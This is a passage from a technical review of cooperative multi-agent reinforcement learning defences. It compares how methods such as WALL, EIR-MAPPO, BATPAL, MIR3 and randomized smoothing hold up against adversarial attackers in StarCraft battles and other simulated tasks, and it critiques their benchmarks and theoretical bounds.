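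EGA was also a poor guide to the worst case. On average, it did no more damage to ROMANCE teams than random attacks did, and on 3m it did less. The team won 85.8% of the time under EGA and 71.6% under random attack. Yuan and colleagues had found a similar difference on this map. Lee and colleagues say they used the same K for every attack in testing, so a larger budget for the random attacks can't explain the difference here.

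### What counts as an equal budget

The budgets were equal in only one sense. Lee and colleagues define K as the number of steps on which the attack changes the team's actions, however many agents it strikes at once. Yuan and colleagues counted each forced action separately. The next table uses Yuan's count and lists the budgets beside the main results. The other columns show win rates in percent.

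| Map | Forced actions, EGA | Forced actions, Wolfpack | QMIX, EGA | QMIX, Wolfpack | ROMANCE, EGA | ROMANCE, Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 4 | 4 | 66.5 | 31.0 | 85.8 | 34.8 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 8 | 8 | 72.4 | 84.4 | 91.0 | 98.6 |
| 2s3z | 8 | 14 | 54.0 | 39.8 | 79.8 | 62.4 |
| 8m | 4 | 10 | 71.2 | 11.4 | 90.9 | 28.6 |
| 1c3s5z | 8 | 26 | 83.0 | 59.2 | 89.6 | 81.2 |
| MMM | 8 | 26 | 70.6 | 10.4 | 87.8 | 48.8 |

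On four of the maps, Wolfpack could force more actions than EGA, up to three times as many. Some of its extra damage there may come from disrupting more agents. But its choice of targets and timing also mattered, at least on 8m and MMM. When Lee and colleagues randomized the targets and timing but kept the number of attacks the same, the attack did less damage to QMIX.

Wolfpack and EGA can be compared at equal numbers of forced actions only on 3m and 3s_vs_3z, and the results differ. On 3s_vs_3z, Wolfpack did less damage than EGA to both ROMANCE and QMIX. On 3m it did far more, and almost all of ROMANCE's advantage over QMIX disappeared. Lee and colleagues found nearly the same on 3m in their later paper on IBAL, which shares three authors with the Wolfpack paper. Their ROMANCE teams won 88.5% of battles under EGA and 41.0% under Wolfpack, while QMIX won 38.8% under Wolfpack.

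On the 3m map, a Wolfpack attack lies within ROMANCE's own threat model because it strikes one agent at a time, forces the same kind of action as EGA, and uses four forced actions, the limit for which Yuan and colleagues had trained ROMANCE on that map. The drop of about 51 points is therefore strong evidence that the ROMANCE-trained agents had overfitted to their attacker generator. One possible cause is the penalty for frequent attacks, since Wolfpack makes its four strikes in a row.

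However, the paper reports the attack budgets inconsistently. The results table gives four attack steps on 3m and eight on 3s_vs_3z, while the list of settings gives the reverse. If the budget on 3m was eight, it was twice what ROMANCE had trained for, but the comparison between the two attacks would still be fair because EGA would have had the same budget.

### WALL: training against the pack

WALL trains a team with QMIX or a similar algorithm while Wolfpack attacks the team. The attack uses the team's current value estimates, so its targets and timing change as the team learns.

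Recordings from 8m suggest that WALL teams learned to send other units when the usual helpers couldn't act. The undefended team lost its first target to concentrated fire and then lost the battle. In the WALL team, units that could still act spread out to disperse enemy fire, and the healthier ones moved forward to protect the first target.

WALL also did well against attacks it hadn't trained on. It won 93.6% of battles under EGA, while ROMANCE, which had trained against that kind of attacker, won 87.5%. Under random attack, it won 95.9%, compared with 89.4% for the team trained against random attacks. Results were similar with the two other learning algorithms. Under Wolfpack, WALL averaged 91.0% with VDN and 92.6% with QPLEX, and no other defence averaged more than about 65% with either.

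Two features of the comparison favour WALL. On MMM, its training allowed up to 52 forced actions per battle, whereas Yuan and colleagues allowed 8 when they trained ROMANCE. WALL's advantage may therefore come partly from practice against heavier attacks rather than coordinated ones. Lee and colleagues also tuned WALL's training settings for the best performance but left the other defences at their designers' settings.

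None of the tests used more attack steps than WALL had faced in training, and those on 8m, 1c3s5z and MMM used half as many. Lee and colleagues varied the number of attacks in training from one to four per battle and tested the resulting teams against the default Wolfpack attack. Two attacks worked best on 8m and four on MMM. Teams trained with too few were less robust, and on 8m too many made it hard to learn a defence. These results help in choosing a training budget, but they don't show how quickly WALL's performance falls when an attacker exceeds that budget.

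### No attacker trained against the finished team

Lee and colleagues trained their test attackers in separate runs and do not report training one against a finished WALL team. WALL's 93.4% under Wolfpack therefore measures its performance against new copies of the attacker it trained with. Its scores under EGA and random attack are better evidence of generalization, but both attacks are weaker than Wolfpack and usually strike fewer agents.

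These results show that training against Wolfpack also protects a team against some simpler attacks on actions, but they can't show how WALL would do against an attacker that had studied it. Such an attacker might let the first helpers act and strike the units that replace them, or spread its strikes over the battle. On 8m, where WALL did worst under Wolfpack, the tests show only that its robust value is at most 83.6% for that attack budget.

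An attacker that learned which actions to force might also do more damage with the same number of strikes. In the IBAL paper, Lee and colleagues observed that forcing the lowest-scored action often made units move back and forth. They attribute this to QMIX's estimates, which can be unreliable for actions far from the best one. EGA and Wolfpack both force the lowest-scored action, so neither ROMANCE nor WALL trained against an attacker without this weakness.

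### Later tests of WALL

For the IBAL paper, the group trained new WALL teams for 10 million steps with the original code. The teams again did well under Wolfpack and EGA, winning about 92% of battles on average against each. They also had some protection against an attack on observations. When the fast gradient sign method altered one randomly chosen agent's observations at each step, WALL won 89% of battles on average and QMIX won 74%. But the 2020 experiments showed that this attack is weak, and on 3m WALL did no better than QMIX.

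The collapse on 8m under the interaction-breaking attack, described earlier, was typical. WALL won 0% to 26% of battles on the other five maps. Over all six maps it averaged 14%, about the same as ROMANCE, and QMIX averaged 6%. The IBAL teams won 78% to 92%, so better-prepared teams could win these battles.

The new attack was well outside WALL's threat model. It masks observations, has no limit on the number of attack steps, and forces one agent's action at every step on the three smallest maps. WALL's losses are therefore weak evidence of whether it had overfitted to Wolfpack within its original budget, as ROMANCE apparently had to EGA.

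The group also removed one randomly chosen unit from the team, with no attacker present. The table gives the win rates in percent.

| Map | QMIX | ROMANCE | WALL | IBAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 5.2 | 55.4 | 37.5 | 93.5 |
| 2s3z | 0.0 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 81.7 |
| 8m | 13.3 | 18.8 | 25.4 | 87.0 |
| 1c3s5z | 80.8 | 86.5 | 80.2 | 99.0 |
| MMM | 51.0 | 71.9 | 77.1 | 92.7 |

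WALL had no consistent advantage over ROMANCE, and on 2s3z it lost most of the battles that an IBAL team could win. As with ROMANCE under lasting control, this may be because WALL had trained only against brief disruptions.

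## EIR-MAPPO and BATPAL: inferring which teammate is hostile

EIR-MAPPO and BATPAL prepare a team for an attacker that controls one agent for a whole episode, unlike the short disruptions in ROMANCE and WALL. This gives the other agents time to work out who is hostile and change how they play. Each agent keeps a running estimate, called its belief, of which teammate is hostile, if any, and its policy takes this belief as an extra input. Against a new attacker, the team may fail to identify a hostile agent that behaves unlike those in training, or it may identify the right agent and then respond badly.

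### Hidden types in EIR-MAPPO

Li, Guo and colleagues built EIR-MAPPO on MAPPO. Each agent has a hidden type, cooperative or hostile, which is drawn at random at the start of each training episode and stays fixed throughout. Half the episodes have no hostile agent. The others have exactly one, which is equally likely to be any of the agents, and an attacker chooses all of its actions.

The simplest of their test games illustrates why a belief about a partner's type can help. Two agents play 100 rounds, each choosing one of two actions at the same time. In one state of the game they score if their choices match, and in the other if they differ. An agent that plays predictably can score 100 with a cooperative partner, but a hostile partner that predicts its choices can hold it to zero. An agent that chooses at random scores about 50 with either partner. When half the partners are hostile, both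 approaches average 50, and so does any fixed mix of the two. An agent that knew its partner's type could average 75 by playing predictably with cooperative partners and randomly with hostile ones.

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a belief. Suppose an agent starts by giving a teammate a 10% chance of being hostile, which is odds of 1 to 9. If hostile agents retreat on 80% of steps and cooperative agents on 20%, each retreat multiplies the odds by 4, and each step without a retreat divides them by 4. After one retreat the chance is 31%, and after two it is 64%. If a new attacker instead attacks by charging forward and never retreats, the chance falls below 1% after two steps, so the agent trusts the attacker more than it did at the start.

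Agents can't apply Bayes' rule exactly after deployment, because they don't know how a teammate of each type would act. EIR-MAPPO instead trains a recurrent network, which has a memory, to estimate teammates' types from what an agent has observed. The network learns from episodes with a single attacker policy, which trains alongside the team to minimize the team's reward. The behaviour the network treats as hostile therefore depends on that attacker and how it changes during training.

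Li, Guo and colleagues prove that, given enough time, a team that updates its beliefs does at least as well under worst-case attack as one that relies only on the starting odds. The proof depends on exact beliefs converging to the truth, so it doesn't cover the first steps of an episode, when a short battle may already be lost.

### EIR-MAPPO against four kinds of attack

In the main test, Li, Guo and colleagues froze each trained team, including its belief network, and trained a new adaptive attacker to control one agent. They repeated this for every agent in five separately trained teams per environment. The environments were the matching game, a foraging task with four agents, and a SMAC battle of four marines against three.

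Under attack, EIR-MAPPO teams came close to the highest scores that Li, Guo and colleagues considered achievable: 50 in the matching game, 1.0 in foraging and 20 in SMAC. They did about as well as teams that were given the true types. Without an attack, they did about as well as plain MAPPO.

The other tests used an agent that acted at random, an agent with corrupted observations, and attackers transferred from other teams. Averaged over all the attacks, EIR-MAPPO scored 5.81% higher than the other methods in the matching game, 5.88% higher in foraging and 25.45% higher in SMAC. Some other methods did better against individual attacks in the matching game. Li, Guo and colleagues attribute this to chance, since a predictable policy sometimes happens to do well against a predictable attacker.

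EIR-MAPPO held up against corrupted observations even though it had not trained against them, a rare case of a defence carrying over to another attack channel. In line with the earlier argument, Li, Guo and colleagues explain that observation attacks work only by changing agents' actions.

Two design choices made the tests easier. The team had four marines against three, so the loyal marines still matched the enemy in number after one turned hostile. In the foraging task, Li, Guo and colleagues switched off collisions so that a hostile agent couldn't attack by physically blocking its teammates, but a hijacked warehouse robot could do that by parking in a doorway.

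They also compared EIR-MAPPO with a version that had no belief network. In one recorded battle without it, the hostile marine advanced, and two half-healthy teammates apparently took this for help and fell back, leaving a badly damaged marine exposed. EIR-MAPPO's marines concentrated their fire, and healthy ones moved forward to shield the weak. However, the listed settings give memory only to the belief network, so removing it also removed the team's memory. A team with memory but no explicit estimate of types might have made up some of the difference.

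### Severity bands in BATPAL

Kazari and Dán designed BATPAL to fix three weaknesses of training against one worst-case attacker. First, a real attacker may have a different goal, or a unit may only be faulty, and the best defence against the worst case can work poorly in either situation. Second, training can settle on an attacker that is more damaging than its close variants but not the most damaging overall. Third, the team's beliefs can overfit to the behaviour of the one attacker it trained against.

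BATPAL therefore trains a team against several attackers that do different amounts of damage. It measures the damage on a reference team that was trained without an attacker and then frozen. π₀ denotes the reference team's policies, Vmax its value without an attack, and Vmin its value when the compromised agent does as much harm as possible. An attacker's severity is the loss it causes divided by the greatest possible loss, Vmax − Vmin, as in the test of ROMANCE. BATPAL divides the range from 0 to 1 into K equal bands, with K = 4 in the main experiments. On 2s3z, Kazari and Dán set Vmax to 15.3 and Vmin to 4, so the greatest possible loss is 11.3. An attacker that reduces the reference team's value to 10 causes a loss of 5.3, so its severity is 5.3/11.3, or 0.47, which falls in band 2.

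Every band contains at least one attacker. Suppose the compromised agent follows the most harmful policy with probability α at each step and its usual policy otherwise. As α rises from 0 to 1, the reference team's value falls continuously from Vmax to Vmin, so every level of severity corresponds to some α.

### The worst attacker in each band

For each band, BATPAL looks for the attacker ρ that does the most damage to the team now in training, written π:

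minimize V(π, ρ) subject to l ≤ V(π₀, ρ) ≤ h

Here l and h are the band's limits. On 2s3z, a band 2 attacker should hurt the current team as much as it can, but it must leave the reference team with a value between about 9.7 and 12.5. If the current team learns to cope with one kind of moderate sabotage, the attacker can switch to another that harms the reference team about as much. Without the constraint, all four attackers might learn the same highly damaging behaviour.

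Each attacker plays half its training games with the current team and half with the reference team. To keep it inside its band, Kazari and Dán add a penalty to the quantity it minimizes:

V(π, ρ) − λ · log(V(π₀, ρ) − l) − λ · log(h − V(π₀, ρ))

The penalty grows without limit as the reference team's value approaches either end of the band. λ sets the penalty's strength and is 0.1 in SMAC. If an attacker leaves its band anyway, training pushes it back towards the middle.

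Kazari and Dán prove that a version of this method with carefully chosen step sizes converges, under assumptions about its estimates and starting point. The attacker it converges to may be the most harmful only among similar attackers. The step sizes take a lot of computation, so they instead used a version that limits how much an attacker's policy can change in one update, a standard technique called clipping.

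The team learns at the same time as the attackers. Its belief covers which agent is hostile and which band the attacker belongs to. With five agents and four bands, there are 21 possibilities, including no attack.

The training schedule may leave the attackers weaker than the theory assumes. Kazari and Dán's argument for the method relies on two-timescale training. In practice, the team and attackers use the same learning rate, and at most one of the four attackers is updated with each team update. Each attacker therefore gets at most about a quarter as many updates as the team. In SMAC, EIR-MAPPO instead updates its attacker five times as often as its team.

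### The regret bound

Kazari and Dán judge a team by its regret, which is how much worse it does against an attacker than the best possible team would:

regret(π, ρ) = max over π′ of V(π′, ρ) − V(π, ρ)

Bayesian regret is the average regret over the attackers and compromised agents the team expects to meet. Unlike the robust value, regret separates avoidable losses from unavoidable ones. For example, a team with one hostile member has zero regret in the foraging task that needs every agent, because no policy could do better.

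Their bound covers an attacker in band k and a team that has the best possible worst case against that band:

regret ≤ k · (Vmax − Vmin) / K

The proof takes three steps. First, no team can score more than Vmax against the attacker. Second, the band's team does at least as well in the worst case as the reference team would. Third, the reference team loses at most k/K of the range, by BATPAL's definition of the band. The next table gives the result for 2s3z with four bands.

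| Band | Severity | Reference team's value | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 0.25 | 12.5 to 15.3 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 9.7 to 12.5 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 6.8 to 9.7 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 to 1 | 4.0 to 6.8 | 11.3 |

With a single band, the bound is 11.3 for every attacker. Dividing the attackers into four bands lowers it to 2.8 for the mildest attackers, so a team can prepare for an attack without losing much if the attack turns out to be weak.

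The bound is weaker than it seems, however. The undefended reference team also satisfies it, because that team's own losses define the bands. In band 4 the bound is the whole range, so any team satisfies it. The bound also assumes that agents see the full state and that training finds the exact optimum. It applies to a team prepared for one known band, while BATPAL trains a single team that must infer the band as it plays.

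Kazari and Dán also prove that attackers from different bands must behave differently. Averaged over pairs of attackers, the KL divergence between their policies is at least

(1 − γ)² · (Vmax − Vmin)² · (K − 2) / (12K)

With γ = 0.99 and four bands on 2s3z, this is about 0.0005, slightly less than the divergence for the barely affected agent in the Wolfpack example. Attackers could therefore satisfy the guarantee and still be almost identical. The attackers in the experiments may differ far more, but the theorem doesn't establish that they do.

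### Every defence against every attacker

Kazari and Dán tested BATPAL in two SMAC battles, a foraging task with five agents, and Spread, a particle environment in which three agents cover landmarks. They used ten attackers in each environment. Four came from BATPAL's training, three had trained against the rival defences, and the other three, ACT, DYN-1 and DYN-2, were not used to train any defence.

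The table shows the percentage of battles won on 2s3z. Gen-Maxmin is a team version of two-timescale training. As before, the last column is for teams trained against each attacker separately.

| Attacker | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | Gen-Maxmin | RAP | Trained against this attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 96 | 98 | 94 | 100 |
| Severity 1 | 66 | 49 | 84 | 79 | 96 |
| Severity 2 | 55 | 12 | 18 | 39 | 94 |
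| Severity 3 | 60 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 73 |
| Severity 4 | 70 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 73 |
| Trained against EIR-MAPPO | 38 | 20 | 4 | 17 | 65 |
| Trained against Gen-Maxmin | 50 | 15 | 64 | 47 | 69 |
| Trained against RAP | 51 | 19 | 1 | 58 | 64 |
| ACT | 72 | 35 | 22 | 20 | 75 |
| DYN-1 | 52 | 27 | 12 | 21 | 83 |
| DYN-2 | 71 | 56 | 57 | 74 | 90 |

BATPAL's lowest win rate was 38%, while each of the other defences fell to 8% or less against at least one attacker. BATPAL had an advantage in the four severity rows because it had trained against those attackers. It had the best result against three of the other six attackers. Gen-Maxmin and RAP each beat it against the attacker they had trained with, and RAP led by 3 points under DYN-2. That lead could easily be chance, because each figure comes from 250 battles and has a standard error of about 3 points from sampling alone.

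EIR-MAPPO did far worse here than in its designers' tests, winning only 20% of battles against the attacker trained against it. One likely reason is the map, where one hostile unit leaves four loyal ones to fight five enemies.

BATPAL had more trouble with moderate attackers than with the most severe ones. It won 70% of battles at severity 4 but only 55% at severity 2, although a team prepared for the severity 2 attacker won 94%. A hostile unit that does less damage may look less suspicious. Kazari and Dán cite earlier work that found a trade-off between how much damage an attack does and how abnormal it appears to teammates.

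### Who ACT trained against

Kazari and Dán trained ACT and the two DYN attackers against frozen teammates but do not say which team those teammates came from. If the teammates came from each finished defence in turn, the three attackers were adaptive. If the teammates came from a single team, such as the reference team, the attackers were transferred for every other defence in the table.

The second reading fits the paper better, because the paper counts ten attackers in total and training a separate ACT for each defence would have produced more. The results also support this reading. An attacker trained against the finished BATPAL team should do at least as much damage as one trained against a different team, yet BATPAL won 72% of battles against ACT and only 38% to 51% against the attackers trained against the three rival defences. Either ACT did not train against BATPAL, or its training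 produced a weak attack.

In both cases, BATPAL's robust value on 2s3z is at most about 38%. The 72% under ACT shows that the team can handle one attacker it didn't train with, but not how it would do against an attacker trained against a copy of it. EIR-MAPPO was tested against that kind of attacker.

### How close BATPAL comes to no regret

Kazari and Dán conclude that BATPAL achieves almost no regret against various unseen attacks. For each attacker, the next table gives BATPAL's score followed by the score of the team trained against that attacker. SMAC figures are win rates, and the others are rewards on a scale from 0 to 100.

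| Environment | ACT | DYN-1 | DYN-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 35 / 50 | 53 / 71 | 59 / 53 |
| Spread | 81 / 83 | 67 / 77 | 72 / 73 |
| 2s3z | 72 / 75 | 52 / 83 | 71 / 90 |
| MMM | 89 / 87 | 82 / 90 | 92 / 96 |

In six of the twelve comparisons, BATPAL beat the prepared team or came within 5 points of it. In the other six, including all four under DYN-1, it was at least 8 points behind. The claim fits Spread and MMM fairly well, but it doesn't fit foraging under ACT or 2s3z under either DYN attacker.

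True regret may be larger than these gaps. BATPAL beat the prepared team by 6 points in one case and by 2 in another, so the prepared teams were probably not always the best possible, and stronger ones would widen the gaps. As with the search for a worst-case attacker, a tester can find a good defender without knowing whether it is the best.

BATPAL was not clearly the best defence on 11m, a larger SMAC battle. Against the attacker trained against EIR-MAPPO, BATPAL won 29% of battles, while EIR-MAPPO won 51% and RAP won 49%. That 29% was BATPAL's lowest win rate across the seven attackers on this map, compared with lows of 39% for EIR-MAPPO and 40% for RAP. Kazari and Dán report no results on this map for ACT or the DYN attackers. BATPAL did much better on 1c3s5z, where its lowest win rate was 87% and no other defence's lowest was above 64%.

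Kazari and Dán also trained a version for three compromised agents on MMM, treating the three as a single agent with a combined action. The computation needed grows quickly, because there are 120 ways to choose three units out of ten. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Compromised units | Attacker | BATPAL | Gen-Maxmin | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Severity 1 | 64 | 68 | 40 |
| 2 | DYN-1 | 44 | 16 | 27 |
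| 2 | ACT | 32 | 6 | 24 |
| 3 | Severity 1 | 28 | 18 | 14 |
| 3 | DYN-1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | ACT | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With three units under ACT, every team lost every battle. Kazari and Dán suggest that the task had become too hard. They may be right, but they don't report results for a team trained against that attacker, so it is unclear whether seven loyal units could have won. If they couldn't have, BATPAL's regret would be zero even though it lost every battle. These tests also never used more compromised agents than the team had trained for, so they don't show how a team trained for one hostile agent would cope with two.

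### From three bands to four

The number of bands, K, made a surprising difference on 2s3z. Under ACT, BATPAL won 16% of battles with K = 3, 72% with K = 4, and 79% with K = 5. Increasing K from three to four also raised its win rate from 23% to 52% under DYN-1 and from 10% to 38% against the attacker trained against EIR-MAPPO.

Kazari and Dán say that more bands generally make a team more robust, as one would expect. But the theory doesn't predict a jump this large, because adding a fourth band only makes the bands somewhat narrower. The improvement also wasn't steady, since EIR-MAPPO, which they describe as a special case of BATPAL with one type of attacker, had a 35% win rate under ACT, higher than BATPAL with three bands. On MMM the number of bands hardly mattered, with win rates of 87%, 89% and 88% under ACT.

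Luck in a single training run could explain part of the jump, and the comparison doesn't report the spread between runs. Other settings may matter as much. Li, Mao and colleagues found that tuning training settings alone substantially improved robustness, including for methods designed to be robust. They also found that parameter sharing, in which all agents use the same network, can reduce robustness. BATPAL and EIR-MAPPO both use parameter sharing.

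This makes K hard to choose in advance. If a designer tried several values and kept the one that did best under ACT, ACT would no longer test generalization, because it would have helped shape the defence. More bands also require more attacker networks and usually more training. With four bands on 2s3z, BATPAL took about 12% longer to train than EIR-MAPPO over the same number of game steps.

### Is variety enough?

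Kazari and Dán replaced parts of BATPAL one at a time to see which mattered. The table shows win rates in percent on 2s3z against attackers that BATPAL did not train against.

| Version | No attack | ACT | DYN-1 | Trained against Gen-Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full BATPAL | 98 | 72 | 52 | 50 |
| Fixed, varied attackers | 94 | 42 | 14 | 19 |
| No belief | 96 | 33 | 30 | 36 |
| True type supplied | 100 | 34 | 42 | 39 |
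| Attacker updates without clipping | 96 | 41 | 38 | 41 |

In the second version, the team trained against four fixed attackers, each balancing damage against detectability differently. It won 42% of battles under ACT, and Kazari and Dán conclude that diversity is necessary but not sufficient. Its 14% win rate under DYN-1 is more striking, because DYN-1 is the same general kind of attacker as the four used in training. The team had evidently overfitted to those four, even though they were chosen to differ.

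However, the four attackers in this comparison both lacked severity bands and stopped learning, while BATPAL's attackers keep adapting to the team. Training a team against four attackers that keep learning but have no bands would show which difference mattered. In Spread, using the fixed attackers lowered performance under ACT by only 3 points, so the result also depends on the task.

Removing the belief cut the win rate under ACT from 72% to 33%. Giving the team the true type resulted in a win rate of only 34%, even though the team no longer had to infer it. Kazari and Dán explain that the type describes an attack's severity, not its actual behaviour, so a correct label can still lead to the wrong response. An uncertain belief may instead lead the team to hedge between responses.

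Another possible explanation is memory. As in EIR-MAPPO, the listed settings give memory to the belief network but not to the networks that choose actions, so supplying the true type removes their only summary of how the teammate has behaved. The team may need the belief network more to track recent behaviour than to identify who is hostile. Results on Spread were again mixed, with the true type raising the score from 67 to 78 under DYN-1 but lowering it from 81 to 75 under ACT.

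### An attacker that cooperates first

A hostile agent can also try to avoid detection by cooperating at first. In the earlier example, two retreats were enough to raise the estimated chance that a teammate was hostile above 50%. If the agent first spends five steps without retreating, the estimated odds that it is hostile fall from 1 to 9 to 1 to 9,216, and it then takes seven retreats to pass 50%. The five cooperative steps therefore allow five extra hostile ones, which helps the attacker if the later steps decide the battle, but not if its early help has already won the battle for the team.

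An exact Bayesian agent that expects hostile teammates to cooperate at first would treat early cooperation as only weak evidence that a teammate is benign, and would remain suspicious. A belief network can learn to do the same only if the attackers it trains against also cooperate at first.

BATPAL's attackers could in principle learn to delay their attack, since they train to hurt a team that is using its beliefs. The severity bands may even encourage this, because a mild attacker must leave the reference team almost unharmed, which it can do by cooperating for most of the battle. But if the attackers' networks lack memory, as the settings suggest, an attacker would have to judge when to turn hostile from its current observation alone. Neither Kazari and Dán nor Li, Guo and colleagues report a test with an attacker that deliberately delays.

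DYN-2 puts the most weight on looking normal. On 2s3z, the undefended team did best under DYN-2 and worst under ACT, so looking normal made the attacks less harmful. BATPAL, however, trailed the prepared team by 3 points under ACT, 31 under DYN-1 and 19 under DYN-2. The two less conspicuous attackers therefore caused more avoidable losses, as one would expect if BATPAL's belief about which teammate is hostile were less accurate against them.

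However, an attacker that looks fairly normal throughout is different from one that earns trust and then betrays it. Nothing in particular pushes DYN-2 to concentrate its damage after the belief has settled, and if it trained against some other team, it could not have learned what misleads BATPAL's belief network. A more direct test would make the compromised agent cooperate for a set number of steps before handing control to ACT, with the delay varied across runs. The undefended team should face the same delays, to show how much of any change comes from the agent's early help.

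The attacker could also try to make a loyal agent look hostile. For example, a hostile unit could draw enemy fire onto a teammate, forcing that teammate to retreat and look like the traitor. If the others stopped relying on that teammate, the attacker would have disabled two agents while controlling only one. A team that doesn't form beliefs about which member is hostile doesn't have this weakness, so a test of a belief-based defence should include attackers that can learn to exploit it.

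## MIR3 and smoothing: defences that do not depend on one training attacker

ROMANCE, WALL and BATPAL teams all trained against simulated attackers, and all did worse against some attackers that behaved differently. A team that never faces an attacker in training cannot overfit to one, but it can still be fragile, as undefended QMIX teams are, so it needs another source of robustness. MIR3 trains a team in ordinary games but discourages its members from reacting strongly to what they observe. Randomized smoothing adds noise to observations, which lets designers prove that no sufficiently small change to those observations will alter an agent's action, however the attacker finds it.

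### Penalizing dependence on history

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) introduced MIR3, which subtracts a penalty from the team's reward at every training step:

training reward = r − λ · I(h; a)

Here h is the agents' histories, a is their actions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. I(h; a) is the mutual information between the two, which measures how much knowing the history helps to predict the action:

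I(h; a) = H(a) − H(a | h)

H(a) is the entropy of the action, which measures how uncertain the action is to someone who hasn't seen the history. H(a | h) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the history.

Suppose a soldier sees a teammate advance on half of all steps. If the soldier always copies the teammate, its action is fully predictable from the history but has even odds without it, so the mutual information between history and action is ln 2, or 0.69. A second soldier advances 60% of the time after the teammate advances and 40% of the time otherwise, which gives a mutual information of only 0.02. A hostile teammate that never advances will hold the first soldier back for the whole battle, while the second will still advance on 40% of steps. However, the second soldier often fails to match a loyal teammate's actions.

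The penalty discourages reliance on useful information as well as misplaced trust. An agent needs its history to know where the enemy is, and EIR-MAPPO and BATPAL teams use theirs to work out who is hostile. Low mutual information also does not guarantee robustness. In the two-entrance example, a team that always guards left has zero mutual information because it does the same thing whatever it sees, but its worst case is 0.1. MIR3 therefore depends on the ordinary reward to rule out bad policies, and its designers kept λ at 0.0005 or less.

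### What the bound establishes

MIR3's designers define an objective, J, that adds the team's performance in ordinary games to its average performance when worst-case attackers control different groups of agents. J also includes entropy terms that favour varied actions. They argue that

J(π) ≥ E[ Σ over steps of (r − λ · I(h; a)) ]

where the expectation covers ordinary games only. MIR3 maximizes the right-hand side, so it can raise a lower bound on J without simulating an attacker.

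The proof assumes that every history is equally likely when averaged over all the attack scenarios. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* acknowledges that this may not hold in every environment and that the bound can be loose. The proof also assumes that the attacker picks each action with a probability inversely proportional to the loyal agent's. If a loyal agent would pick three actions 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, this attacker picks them about 9%, 30% and 61% of the time. A worst-case attacker would instead take the most damaging action every time.

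A more basic problem is that the bound doesn't guarantee any minimum performance against an attacker. If rewards are never negative and agents choose from a fixed list of actions, as is usual in SMAC, J equals the ordinary reward plus terms that can't be negative, so it is at least as large as the ordinary reward. Subtracting a penalty from the right-hand side only makes the inequality easier to satisfy, so it holds even for a team that scores nothing under attack. The case for MIR3 therefore rests on its experiments.

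### MIR3 against newly trained attackers

The main tests used six SMAC tasks and two learning algorithms, QMIX and MADDPG. In MADDPG, each agent learns its own policy using a network that receives every agent's actions during training. MIR3's designers found that one hostile agent made the standard battles unwinnable, so they gave the team extra units, such as four marines against three.

Each defence was tested against adaptive attackers. Each finished team was frozen, and a new attacker was trained to control one of its agents. This was repeated for every agent in five separately trained teams.

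The rival defences all prepare agents for attack during training. M3DDPG, ROMAX and ERNIE train each agent to treat every other agent as potentially hostile, while ROM-Q trains them against different choices of compromised agent. MIR3 was more robust than all four on all six tasks, with both learning algorithms, and it stayed ahead when the attacker controlled two agents. Without an attack, teams trained with MIR3 did about as well as undefended teams.

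The rival defences did well against the attackers they trained against but failed against the new ones. MIR3's designers suggest that ROM-Q's training attackers never came close to the worst case because training had to cover many choices of compromised agent and explored each too little. These failures are direct evidence of a generalization gap in max-min training, although the comparison left out ROMANCE and EIR-MAPPO.

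Recordings from the four-against-three battle fit the idea that MIR3 reduces harmful dependence on teammates. Under attack, undefended MADDPG marines moved forward without shooting and died. Marines with the other defences were harder to mislead, but they stopped concentrating their fire on one enemy. MIR3's marines still concentrated theirs, though in a nine-against-eight battle even they sometimes failed to coordinate.

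With MADDPG in the four-against-three battle, values of λ up to 0.0005 made the team more robust, but with larger values it did badly both with and without an attack. The value 0.0005 was chosen from these results, so MIR3's score on that map is not a fully independent test.

MIR3 was also tested on a task in which ten robots must gather at one point. Undefended robots learned to form a tight group and then wait for the rest, so a hostile robot that never came could keep them waiting forever. In simulation, the MIR3 robots chased the hostile robot instead, although they had never met one in training.

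When the policies were transferred to ten small e-puck2 robots in a two-metre-square arena, MIR3's average reward was 14.29% higher than the best rival's. The robots no longer chased the attacker, but they gathered without being drawn away by it. The attackers had trained only in simulation, so they had not adapted to how the real robots moved.

MIR3 takes little extra computation. In the gathering task, it needed 0.63 seconds per round of training, compared with 0.61 for the undefended team and 1.57 to 2.82 for the other defences. Its designers say max-min training may still work better when there are few possible threats. This is plausible, since the teams that Kazari and Dán prepared for one known attacker won most of their battles.

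### How randomized smoothing certifies an action

Tests with trained attackers, including MIR3's, give only an upper bound on robust value. Randomized smoothing can provide a lower bound. *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) applied it to teams, using a theorem that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter had proved for classifiers in 2019.

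A smoothed agent makes many copies of its observation, adds separate random noise to each, and checks which action its policy would take for each copy. It then takes the most common action. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose the most common action wins at least a share p_A of the votes and no other action wins more than p_B. Then the winner stays the same for any change to the observation with an L2 size of at most

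R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

R is the certified radius, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.1 and vote shares of 90% and 10%, R is about 0.128. The theorem holds because a small change to the observation shifts the noisy copies only slightly. The old and new distributions of copies overlap so much that too few votes can change to alter the result.

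The guarantee covers every change within the radius, so it applies to old, new and adaptive attackers. The agent estimates the vote shares from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99%.

This confidence is harder to maintain for a team. Each agent has its own radius, and the team's radius is the smallest of these. Four agents acting for 25 steps produce 100 guarantees, and if each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error could be as high as 100%. Mu and colleagues correct for the number of agents at each step and apply a stricter test to agents whose actions matter more. Their method drops agents that fail the test, so the radius for that step covers only the agents that passed.

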